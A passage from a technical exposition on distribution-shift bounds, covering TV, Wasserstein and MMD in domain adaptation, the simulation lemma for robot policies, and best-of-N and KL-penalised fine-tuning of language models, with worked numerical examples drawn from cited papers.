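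| Dudley metric | Steepness plus largest absolute value at most 1 | Linear program | At most of order n^(−1/D) for D > 2 |
| MMD | Norm at most 1 in the kernel's space | Closed formula | At most of order n^(−1/2) for any D |

The rates for Wasserstein and Dudley assume a bounded convex region, and the MMD rate assumes a bounded kernel. At these rates, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data for Wasserstein and four times as much for MMD. The simulation results were consistent with these rates. With up to about 900 samples from each distribution, the Wasserstein estimate improved more slowly as the number of dimensions rose from 5 to 100, while in one MMD experiment the error curves for 25, 50 and 100 dimensions were almost the same. The test of the Dudley metric used only one dimension.

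The closed formula for MMD averages the kernel k over pairs of samples:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where x and x′ come from one sample and y and y′ from the other. It's simple, fast and, for text, usually the wrong distance for a guarantee. Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier's error jumps from 0 to 1 where an embedding crosses the decision boundary. The jump has unlimited steepness and, for a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian, no finite norm, so neither Wasserstein nor MMD gives any finite bound on the error rate. MMD does give a lower bound on TV, which can prove that two domains differ but can't show that a classifier is safe to move.

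### When the representations match and the classifier fails

Two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the source error and the distance, can be estimated without target labels, which suggests training a neural network to make both small. The network can learn a representation of the reviews that predicts sentiment in the source but doesn't let a domain classifier tell source from target. DANN, a method that Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, does this by training the network to increase the domain classifier's error.

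Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this succeeds completely and the classifier still fails. Each situation is a number. Source numbers are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2. Target numbers are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that returns 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every number in both domains correctly.

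The representation adds 1 to each source number and subtracts 1 from each target number. Both domains are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every distance between them is 0. But the correct label is 1 above 1/2 in the source and 1 below 1/2 in the target. Any classifier that uses only the representation gives each value a label that is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no errors in the source is wrong about the whole target.

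| | Source error | Distance d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, best classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Matched representation, best source classifier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is 1 in both rows. In the first row, d is 1 because a classifier that returns 1 from −1 to 0 and one that always returns 0 in both domains disagree on all of the source and none of the target. Matching the representations moved the whole bound from d, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, to λ, which takes target labels to estimate. A similar failure could happen in text with a representation that keeps only whether a review mentions a sleepless night. If half of the thriller reviews and half of the fridge reviews mention one, the domains match exactly, but a classifier that is right about every thriller review could be wrong about every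 fridge review.

Checking λ requires a small number of labelled target reviews. With 400, one can estimate the classifier's target error to within about five percentage points, which makes the bound unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling functions, like the last term of the TV bound. In the matched representation this term is also 1. They say the term is smaller than λ on the original numbers if H contains the classifiers that return 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere, and they give λ as 1. However, the classifier that returns 0 only from −1 to −1/2 has a combined error of 1/2, so λ is 1/2 and the two terms are equal.

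Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching the representations must cause errors when the share of positive cases differs between domains. A short argument with TV gives a stronger bound. If the representations match, the classifier returns "positive" equally often in both domains. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between the true share of positives and the share it returns. So if 50% of book reviews and 80% of kitchenware reviews are positive, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues' bound, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL), gives only 0.037.

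Tests of DANN used three sets of digit images with different mixes of digits. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose in the first ten training iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) also gives a case in which matching representations does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source would have transferred. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that when the domains don't overlap, the observed data aren't enough to tell a failure from a success without further assumptions.

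In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), moving to Twitter posts was hard for all five training methods, including DANN. Moving from a mix that included Twitter posts to product reviews was easy, and the classifiers sometimes did better on the reviews than on the mix. TV, Wasserstein and MMD are the same in both directions, so none of them can predict which direction will be harder.

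### How well distances predict real drops

Some studies find that accuracy falls as distance grows. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) measured Wasserstein distances between kinds of human-written text, using the ten features that best separated human from AI writing. Four kinds of text were far from the rest, and three of them had the largest drops in detection performance. The distances came mostly from simple features such as length. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.5 between several dataset distances and a simple classifier's accuracy on images of handwritten digits. That accuracy ranged only from 88% to 94%.

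Other studies find no such link, or the opposite one. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on different language models. For each pair of models, it measured the KL, Wasserstein-2 and Fréchet distances between text embeddings, treating each set of embeddings as Gaussian. All three distances had negative rank correlations with the drop in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human one. AUROC therefore tended to fall less on more distant models.

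*Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) found something similar for classifiers that detect faults on power lines. Across 56 pairs of source and target devices, squared MMD between the classifiers' internal representations had a correlation of −0.384 with the false alarm rate and 0.349 with the missed fault rate (rank correlations −0.190 and 0.045). The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one training run and the pairs share devices. The proposed explanation is that a classifier that wrongly flags most normal signals as faults may squeeze them into a small region of its representation, which lowers the MMD while the error is high. Distances between learned representations depend on the classifier, so a bad classifier can make two domains look similar.

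Which shift is largest can also depend on the distance used. *MASH-Bench* (2026), which classifies records of mass shootings from four databases, found the worst transfer for one database that collects less information about the people involved. Wasserstein and TV, computed feature by feature, were largest for pairs that included that database (TV was 0.48 to 0.69). But squared MMD, computed on all features together, was largest for a pair that didn't include it (0.243).

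For sentiment, the closest recent test is by Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026), in *RADAR*. They treated languages as domains, using embeddings from two models on Amazon reviews in six languages and a second benchmark in eight. They ranked source languages by distance and compared the ranking with the accuracy gained by adding each language to the target's training data. That gain is related to, but different from, the accuracy a classifier loses when it moves. The simplest distance was the gap between the average embeddings of two languages, which is an MMD with linear test functions. A distance based on optimal transport that also accounts for labels did worse in all four comparisons, by 6 to 20 points of rank correlation. Their own measure, which tracks how embeddings change from layer to layer, beat the simple gap by 7 and 31 points on the second benchmark but was 1 to 3 points worse on the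 Amazon reviews.

These mixed results are compatible with the theory, because the bound only limits how far accuracy can fall. A classifier that ignores the features that shifted loses no accuracy, however large the distance is. Accuracy can also fall a lot when the distance is small, if λ is large or the test functions don't include the classifier's errors.

### A bound for one classifier

The distance d covers every pair of classifiers in H, but a company usually wants to know about only one classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) fix that classifier, h, and train a second one, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it as often as possible on the target. They replace d with the critic's rate of disagreement with h on the target minus its rate on the source. The bound holds if this difference is at least as large as the one obtained by using the correct labels in place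 of the critic, and if one labelling rule fits both domains, so that λ is 0.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that the critic is too pessimistic where the domains overlap. They use a domain classifier to find target examples that look like source examples, and give less weight to disagreement on them. They tested both methods on ten image benchmarks and one set of online comments, aiming for a bound that holds 99% of the time. The critic could use either the network's internal features or only its final scores.

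| Method | Average gap to true accuracy, ordinary training | Share of bounds that held | Average gap, domain-matched training | Share of bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 0.284 | 1.00 | 0.189 | 1.00 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, scores | 0.153 | 0.99 | 0.088 | 0.75 |
| Mishra and Liu, features | 0.254 | 0.99 | 0.166 | 0.93 |
| Mishra and Liu, scores | 0.119 | 0.93 | 0.074 | 0.73 |

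A critic limited to the final scores can disagree in fewer ways, so its bound is tighter but fails more often. Similarly, a weak domain classifier understates a distance. When the critic used features and training was ordinary, the bounds nearly always held but were off by more than 25 percentage points on average.

Both methods were least reliable with final scores and domain-matched training, such as DANN. Mishra and Liu explain that matching makes the domains overlap more, which makes their bound more lenient. If the network has also lost information it needed for the target, the bound overestimates the accuracy.

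## A policy tested in an imperfect simulator

Suppose engineers test a warehouse robot's control policy in a simulator before using it on the floor. The simulator is the source Q, the real warehouse is the target P, and the policy is the same in both. Unlike a sentiment classifier's predictions, which don't affect which review comes next, the robot's actions affect what happens next, so small errors in the simulator can accumulate over a run.

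### Markov decision processes and discounting

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the policy chooses an action based on the current state. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. Once the policy is fixed, each state s has a single distribution of next states, Q(·|s) in the simulator and P(·|s) in reality.

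Most work on MDPs discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected total is the same as if rewards were not discounted but the run ended with probability 1 − γ after each step. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

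Let δ be the largest total variation distance between P(·|s) and Q(·|s) over all states. If δ is 0.01, the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on how much an agent has to explore an unknown environment. It limits the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce the usual proof. When the rewards are the same in both environments, it starts from

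$$V_P(s)-V_Q(s)=\gamma\,E_{P(\cdot|s)}[V_P-V_Q]+\gamma\big(E_{P(\cdot|s)}[V_Q]-E_{Q(\cdot|s)}[V_Q]\big)$$

The first term is the difference that remains from the next state on. It is at most γD, where D is the largest difference at any state. The second term compares the averages of one function, V_Q, under two distributions, so the basic inequality applies. V_Q has a range of at most 1/(1 − γ), so the term is at most γδ/(1 − γ). Hence D ≤ γD + γδ/(1 − γ), and

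$$|V_P(s)-V_Q(s)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 99. Since values lie between 0 and 100, it says almost nothing.

Kearns and Singh's original condition limited the error in each transition probability, but small errors can add up over many states. With 1,000 states, a limit of 0.0001 on each error allows a TV distance of up to 0.05. In 2003, Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced this condition with a limit on the error in the whole distribution of next states.

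### Tracking the overlap

The proof is loose because it adds another error of δ at every step, however far the two runs have already diverged. By step 200 its bound on the TV distance is 2, although TV can't exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the simulated and real state distributions.

Both runs start in the same state, so the overlap between their state distributions is 1 at step 0. From any given state, the next-state distributions in the two environments share at least 1 − δ of their probability. Each step therefore preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, which leaves at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. The TV between the two state distributions at step t is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t, and this bound is 0.87 at step 200.

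Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most the same amount. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$|V_P(s)-V_Q(s)|\le\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac1{1-\gamma}-\frac1{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this is 100 − 1/0.0199 = 49.75, about half of the old bound.

| Largest TV per step, δ | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
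| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The old bound equals the tight one to first order in δ, so the improvement is large only when γδ is comparable to 1 − γ or greater. Even with the tight bound, guaranteeing a value within 5 of the simulated one requires δ to be at most about 0.0005, or one misplaced transition in 1,900.

Lobel and Parr also cover runs of a fixed length H without discounting. For H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the old bound is 49.5 and the tight one is 36.6. If the rewards also differ by up to ε_R at each step, the numerator of the second fraction in the discounted formula changes from 1 to 1 − ε_R. With ε_R = 0.05, the discounted bound rises from 49.75 to 52.3.

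In their formula, the transition error ε_T is the summed absolute difference, which is twice the TV, so a TV of 0.01 means ε_T = 0.02. Using 0.01 instead would give 33.1, which is too small to be a valid bound.

### A pair of environments that reaches the bound

Lobel and Parr show that the bound is tight with only two states. Applied to a robot, the states are "working", with a reward of 1 per step, and "broken", with a reward of 0. In the simulator the robot stays in whichever state it starts in. In reality a working robot breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays broken.

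The simulated value of a working robot is 100. The real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25, about 49.75 lower, because the reward continues only if the run hasn't ended and the robot hasn't broken down. The 1% chance of a breakdown at each step has the same effect on the value as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801. The simulator misplaces at most 1% of the next-state probability in any state, but it roughly doubles the robot's value.

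The worst case occurs only if the robot earns the highest reward until the error occurs and the lowest one ever after, and faces the full error of δ at every step while it still works.

### Choosing a policy in the simulator

Engineers usually use the simulator to choose the policy as well as test it. Lobel and Parr compare the policy that is best in the simulator with the one that is best in reality. The chosen policy's real value falls short of the best by at most twice the bound on the error in a single policy's value, because the simulated value may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. The same reasoning gave the factor of two for the two classifiers whose order reversed. With δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 99.5 out of 100.

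Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, study the same loss when costs have no upper limit. There is no finite range R in that case, so they use norms and distances that weight states differently. They also show that rescaling and shifting the cost at each step can tighten the bound.

### The value function as the outcome

The simulation lemma uses nothing about the value function except its largest possible range. An exact formula shows what else matters. Repeatedly applying the first equation of the proof gives

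$$V_P-V_Q=\gamma\sum_s d_P(s)\,\big(E_{P(\cdot|s)}[V_Q]-E_{Q(\cdot|s)}[V_Q]\big)$$

where d_P(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s in the real environment. These visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use this form. Yu and colleagues use its mirror image, with visits in the simulator and the value function of the real environment. One ingredient is always out of reach, because nobody knows the real visits or the real value function before the robot runs.

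Each bracket is a difference in averages of one function, so any IPM can limit it. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, write ρ_F(V) for the multiplier c from the first section, the price of fitting V into the class F. If the one-step distance d_F is at most δ_F in every state, then

$$|V_P-V_Q|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\rho_F(V_Q)\,\delta_F$$

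Suppose the robot's wear level ranges from 0 to 10 and the robot earns 0.5 − 0.02 × level per step. In the simulator the level never changes, so the value is 50 − 2 × level. In reality the level rises by one in 1% of steps, until it reaches 10. A new robot's value is 1.98 lower in reality than in the simulator.

| Distance | Multiplier | One-step distance | Bound (true difference 1.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
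| TV | Range, 20 | 0.01 | 19.8 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Steepness, 2 per level | 0.01 levels | 1.98 |
| MMD, kernel 1 for equal levels and 0 otherwise | Norm, 21.0 | 0.014 | 29.4 |
| MMD, kernel equal to the product of the levels | Norm, 2 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

The per-step TV is the same as for the robot that breaks down, but the effect is 25 times smaller because the wear moves the robot only to a neighbouring state. The product kernel gives such a good bound because its function space contains exactly the straight lines, and this value function is one. Choosing that kernel requires knowing the shape beforehand. Tracking the overlap also tightens the TV bound. Rewards here range over only 0.2, so the tight simulation lemma gives 0.2 × 49.75 = 9.95 instead of 19.8, but 9.95 is still five times the true difference.

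*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) bounds the loss from a policy chosen in an approximate model in two ways. One bound uses the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between the true and approximate next-state distributions. The other measures the error only through the optimal value functions, which amounts to using a test-function class with very few functions. This second distance can be very small, but computing it requires knowing the value functions.

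### When smooth values help

As in the cash programme, which version is smaller depends on how far the misplaced probability moves compared with how far it would have to move for the value to cross its whole range. For the worn robot these distances are 1 level and 10 levels, so the Wasserstein version is smaller than the linear TV version. The Wasserstein version has a larger advantage in many physical simulators. If both the simulator and the real robot are deterministic, any error in the predicted position makes the one-step TV equal to 1, as with the two temperatures in the first section, and the tight simulation lemma gives 99. With an error of a thousandth of a level per step and a steepness of 2, the Wasserstein bound is 0.2.

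A value function is smooth if nearby states give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, and two copies of the environment that start one unit apart are at most L_p apart, on average, after a step of the policy. The difference in reward t steps later is then at most L_r L_p^t, and the discounted sum gives

$$L_V\le\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p}$$

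as long as γL_p is below 1. For the worn robot L_r is 0.02 and L_p is 1, so the limit on the steepness is 2. If nearby states drew together by a tenth at each step, it would be 0.18. If they moved apart by more than about 1% per step, the argument would give no limit at all, because small differences would grow faster than the discount shrinks them. Robots that touch the ground, hit a joint limit or follow a policy with a cutoff often behave like this.

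A sharp drop in the value function can make the Wasserstein bound much looser than the TV bound. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step up to level 9 and 0.3 at level 10, and in reality 1% of steps take it straight to level 10. The value function's steepness is 20 per level and the one-step distance is up to 0.1, so the Wasserstein bound is 198. The TV bound is 19.8, and the true difference for a new robot is 9.95.

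Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also assume smooth values and use Wasserstein-1 to bound how much a change of environment adds to an agent's losses from imperfect actions. For runs of H steps, the part due to a different starting state grows with H. The part due to different transitions grows with H², because an error can occur at every step and then persist through later ones. They trained agents on two small grid games, and larger shifts between training and use did more harm, as the theory predicts. These results support the direction of the effect but give little evidence on whether the bound is close to the real loss.

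### Compressed histories

A robot rarely observes its whole state. It might have a camera but no sensor for wear, in which case it can best base its decisions on the full history of its observations and actions. That history grows without limit, so designers compress it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give keeping only the last few observations as perhaps the simplest example.

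Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, define when such a summary loses nothing. An information state is a summary that predicts the next reward, and its own next value, as well as the full history does. An approximate information state does both with a limited error, ε for the expected reward and δ_F for the distribution of the next summary, measured by any IPM. A small model that runs on summaries then plays the part of the simulator. As Seyedsalehi and colleagues state the result for constant errors, the best value with the full history and the best value in the small model differ by at most

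$$\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\,\rho_F(\tilde V)\,\delta_F}{1-\gamma}$$

where Ṽ is the small model's optimal value function. The policy chosen in the small model loses at most twice this amount compared with the best policy that uses the full history.

The multiplier depends only on the small model, so a designer can compute it. Suppose the reward error is 0.01, the one-step TV is 0.001 and γ is 0.99. The bound is 2.98 if the values in the small model span a range of 20, and 10.9 if they span the largest possible range, 100. The errors ε and δ_F are harder to determine, because they must hold for every history, including those nobody has recorded. Seyedsalehi and colleagues added estimates of both errors to the training objective of a learning algorithm with memory. The new version outperformed a strong existing method, and its performance over time was strongly correlated with the estimated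 errors.

### A penalty for doubtful steps

Yu and colleagues turned the bound into a training method in 2020. Their algorithm, MOPO, learns a simulator from recorded data and then trains a policy in it, but with a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the one-step distance between the simulator and reality after action a in state s, and λ is γ times the multiplier. By their version of the exact formula, a policy's value with the reduced reward never exceeds its real value. The policy can still enter unfamiliar states if the reward there outweighs the penalty. MOReL, published the same year, instead ends a simulated run when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

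The guarantee is valid but can be extremely conservative. For the robot that breaks down, the largest possible range gives λ = 99, so the penalty takes 0.99 from each step's reward of 1. The reduced value is 1, while the real value is 50.25. Yu and colleagues' experiments used a heuristic estimate of the error and showed large gains over earlier methods for learning from recorded data. The penalty was therefore a useful guide, even though the heuristic carries no guarantee.

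### Why a tight bound can be loose for one policy

The tight bound covers every pair of environments with the same δ, so for the engineers' single pair and policy, the expected outcome can change by less than the bound. The exact formula shows several ways this can happen.

Recovery matters most in many systems. Suppose a broken robot is repaired with probability 0.1 at each step, both in the simulator and in reality. In the simulator, a broken robot then has value 90.8, since it will soon be working again, and the range of values is 9.2 instead of 100. The real value of a working robot is 91.7, so the difference is 8.3. The per-step TV is still 0.01 and the tight simulation lemma still gives 49.75, because neither depends on the repair probability.

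The policy may also spend little time in the states where the simulator is wrong. If the simulator mishandles only icy ramps and the robot spends 2% of its discounted time on them, the errors there get a weight of 2%. The lemma instead applies the largest error in any state to all of the robot's time. Errors can also cancel, because the bracketed terms in the exact formula can be positive or negative. For example, a simulator might underestimate the chance of a breakdown in one aisle and overestimate it in another.

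Finally, some simulator errors don't affect a policy's value at all. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static has a total variation distance of nearly 1 from the real environment in every state, yet every policy has the same value in both. The static is irrelevant in the same way as the calendar date in the commuter example, but here nobody has made a list of variables to drop it from.

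These arguments apply only to a policy that the engineers chose without the simulator. A policy that they trained in the simulator may be much closer to the worst case than a typical one, because training raises the simulated value by any available means, including steering the robot towards states where the simulator overestimates the outcome.

### Training the simulator against the policy

Developers usually fit a simulator by maximum likelihood, which minimises the average KL divergence on the recorded data. Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator whose worst policy is least bad:

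$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{\pi}\ |V_P^{\pi}-V_Q^{\pi}|$$

where π ranges over the policies of interest. They also show that likelihood is the wrong target if TV determines the loss. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.75 in a tenth of cases and 0.25 in the rest, and the simulator must use one number for all of them. Maximum likelihood settles on the mean, 0.30, which gives an average TV of 0.09. The median, 0.25, gives 0.05.

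Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so a second neural network, the critic, replaces the search. The critic is a test function trained to make its average on real next states differ as much as possible from its average on simulated ones. The simulator is then trained to shrink that difference. This gives a guarantee for every policy if the training data cover the states those policies visit. The bound contains a constant κ, the largest ratio of a policy's discounted visits to a state and action to their share of the data. Since the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), κ is at least 100 when γ is 0.99. Even with ideal coverage, the TV guarantee is therefore the old simulation lemma with the average error in place of the largest error.

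To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP" with the real transitions and a reward at each step equal to the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions. For any policy, the real and simulated values differ by at most γL_V times the optimal value of the Error-MDP. A policy trained to maximize this reward therefore shows where the simulator needs more data. They call the result a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, and a policy can collect errors that cancel or leave its value unchanged.

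An earlier method in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses similar reasoning. The paper bounds the loss from planning in a learned simulator by the average TV over the states that the policies visit in that simulator, and it uses an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. The method gathers more data in the versions of the environment where the simulator seems least accurate. If TV lies between 0 and 1, the constant in the bound is twice as large as necessary, because half that constant would already cover the full range of the value function.

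Dann and colleagues tested their method on five control tasks. The starting data contained few examples from sensitive regions, where the dynamics change sharply, such as at ground contact or a joint's limit. They measured the error in the predicted next state.

| Task | Error in sensitive regions, maximum likelihood | Error in sensitive regions, new method | Reduction there | Reduction in average error |
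|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times | 0.72 times (it rose) |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times | 1.35 times |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times | 1.47 times |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times | 1.53 times |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times | 1.73 times |

The pendulum result fits the aim of the method, which gave up accuracy in ordinary states to gain accuracy in sensitive ones. But the comparison favours the new method, which could collect new data where its errors were largest, while the maximum likelihood simulator had only the biased starting data. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the new objective and how much from better data.

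A second experiment compared the methods more fairly. Each method collected a million steps of its own data, and the baseline did so with a policy that pursued reward. A new policy then trained only in the finished simulator. On four tasks, policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible performance in the original environment. Policies trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three of the four. The "real" environment in these tests was a standard physics simulation, so the results don't include the friction, sensor noise and worn parts of an actual machine. Dann and colleagues didn't compare the measured differences in value with their bounds.

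Training was sensitive to the limit on the extra weight given to newly collected samples. On the hopper task, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a limit of a factor of 3 and 0.119 with a factor of 10, compared with 0.140 for maximum likelihood. Results also varied much more between runs with the higher limit. The method needs access to the real environment during training, which may not be allowed in a hospital or on a power grid.

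## A language model moved away from its starting policy

In the earlier cases the policy stayed fixed while its surroundings changed, but developers of language models often keep the prompts fixed and change the model's answers. They test a model, steer it towards answers that earn a higher reward, and then want to know how far other measures, such as accuracy or the share of harmful answers, could have moved. The source Q is the original model's distribution of answers, the target P is the steered model's, and f scores each answer between 0 and 1, so R is 1. The developer causes the shift and can sometimes calculate its size in advance.

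### The best of N answers

One way to steer a model needs no training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Suppose a share α of the original model's answers are harmful, and f is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the N answers is, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − α)^N. So

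$$E_P[f]\le 1-(1-E_Q[f])^N$$

Kulynych and Asoodeh prove this for every f between 0 and 1 and every reward model. For graded scores, the chosen answer's score is at most the highest of the N scores. The highest score is at most 1 minus the product of the N values of 1 − f, because one factor is 1 minus the highest score and the others are at most 1. Averaging over independent answers gives the formula.

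The limit is exact if no two answers get the same reward. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that get a lower reward than a given answer. Best-of-N returns that answer when one draw produces it and the other N − 1 rank below it, so its likelihood ratio is N·u^(N−1). This ratio grows with rank, so the filling procedure from the classifier section starts with the highest-ranked answers. The top α share of the original model's answers has probability 1 − (1 − α)^N under best-of-N. The harmful share reaches this limit if the reward model ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one, and falls to α^N if it ranks them all below.

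The same likelihood-ratio formula gives TV and KL. TV is the maximum height of the curve above the diagonal, which is (1 − 1/N)·N^(−1/(N−1)). The average of log u under the target is −1/N, so KL(P‖Q) is log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | TV | KL | Pinsker's bound on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV | Exact limit on a 1% harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 9.6% |
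| 100 | 0.95 | 3.62 | Vacuous | 0.99 | 63% |

Kulynych and Asoodeh report that for N = 10 their bound is 14 percentage points tighter than the one from KL at the worst source average, and 83 points tighter near 0 and 1. The 14 points are the difference between Pinsker's 0.837 and the TV of 0.697. The exact curve allows a rise of 0.697 at a source average of 0.226, which can reach 0.923. Near a source average of 0, the exact curve allows almost no rise while Pinsker's inequality allows 0.837, which accounts for the 83 points. Near 1, the tighter bound matters only for falls, since Pinsker's limit on rises is vacuous there. For example, an accuracy of 0.99 can fall to 0.90 under the exact limit and to 0.15 under Pinsker's.

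Adding the source average to the KL divergence recovers only part of this. For a 1% harmful share, the KL curve from the classifier section gives a limit of 48%, while the exact limit is 9.6%. On a benchmark with many prompts, the exact limit still holds for the average over prompts because its curve is concave, but the actual harmful share can be far below it. For example, if 1% of prompts always get harmful answers and the rest never do, best-of-10 leaves the harmful share at 1%.

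### A penalty on KL divergence

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to earn a high reward r without moving far from where it started. The usual objective is

$$\max_P\ E_P[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With t = 1/β, the best distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(t·r) and rescales the total to 1. No other distribution at the same KL divergence has a higher average reward. If r is 1 for the 10% of answers that pass a test and 0 for the rest, t = 2 raises the pass rate to 45%, at a KL divergence of 0.41. Pinsker's inequality allows 55% for that KL.

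This optimum is hard to sample from. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) approximates it by drawing several candidate reasoning steps from small models and choosing one at random with suitable weights. By Pinsker's inequality, the approximation loses at most R√(KL/2) in reward. The paper's bound on the KL contains the factor e^(2tR), and its experiments use t = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that factor is about 2 × 10^17, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take about 10^19 samples. The method still did about as well as an earlier one that used the same number of samples, so the bound is a poor predictor of its performance.

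### The performance difference lemma

An agent that writes code, runs it and revises it takes several actions, and each one affects what it sees next. The warehouse robot was in the same position, but now the environment stays fixed and the action probabilities in each state s change from Q(·|s) to P(·|s). Let J_Q and J_P be the expected discounted rewards of the old and new policies. The advantage A_Q(s, a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and following the old policy afterwards, compared with following the old policy throughout. The performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), is

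$$J_P-J_Q=\sum_s d_P(s)\sum_a P(a|s)\,A_Q(s,a)$$

where d_P(s) is again the expected discounted number of visits to s, here under the new policy. To prove it, let the new policy act for the first k steps and the old policy take over after that. Delaying the handover by one step changes the expected reward by the average advantage of the new policy's action at that step. Adding up these changes, from an immediate handover to none at all, gives the lemma.

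The old policy's average advantage in any state is zero, so the inner sum equals the difference between the average advantages under P(·|s) and Q(·|s). By the basic inequality, this difference is at most the range of the advantages times the TV between the two distributions. The lemma is exact, but we don't know d_P until we run the new policy.

Schulman and colleagues dealt with this in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), known as TRPO. They replaced d_P with the old policy's visits, d_Q, which the developer can record, and bounded the error. Let L be the resulting estimate of the improvement, ε the largest absolute advantage and δ the largest TV between the two policies in any state. Then

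$$J_P-J_Q\ \ge\ L-\frac{4\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\delta^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

After k steps, the two policies' state distributions differ by at most kδ in TV. The inner sum, which is averaged over those states, lies between −2εδ and 2εδ. The error at step k is therefore at most 4εδ × kδ = 4εkδ², and summing these bounds with discounting gives the penalty above, which is why it contains δ².

The possible improvement L is proportional to δ and the penalty to δ², so a small enough update is sure to help whenever L is positive to first order. But L is at most 2εδ/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 the bound can guarantee an improvement only if δ is below about 0.005. To allow larger steps, TRPO drops the penalty and limits the KL divergence of each update instead. The theory behind TRPO uses TV² ≤ KL, and using Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, would halve the penalty. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016)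 replaces the largest divergence over all states with the average over the states that the old policy visits, which gives a limit on how much one TRPO update can reduce the expected return.

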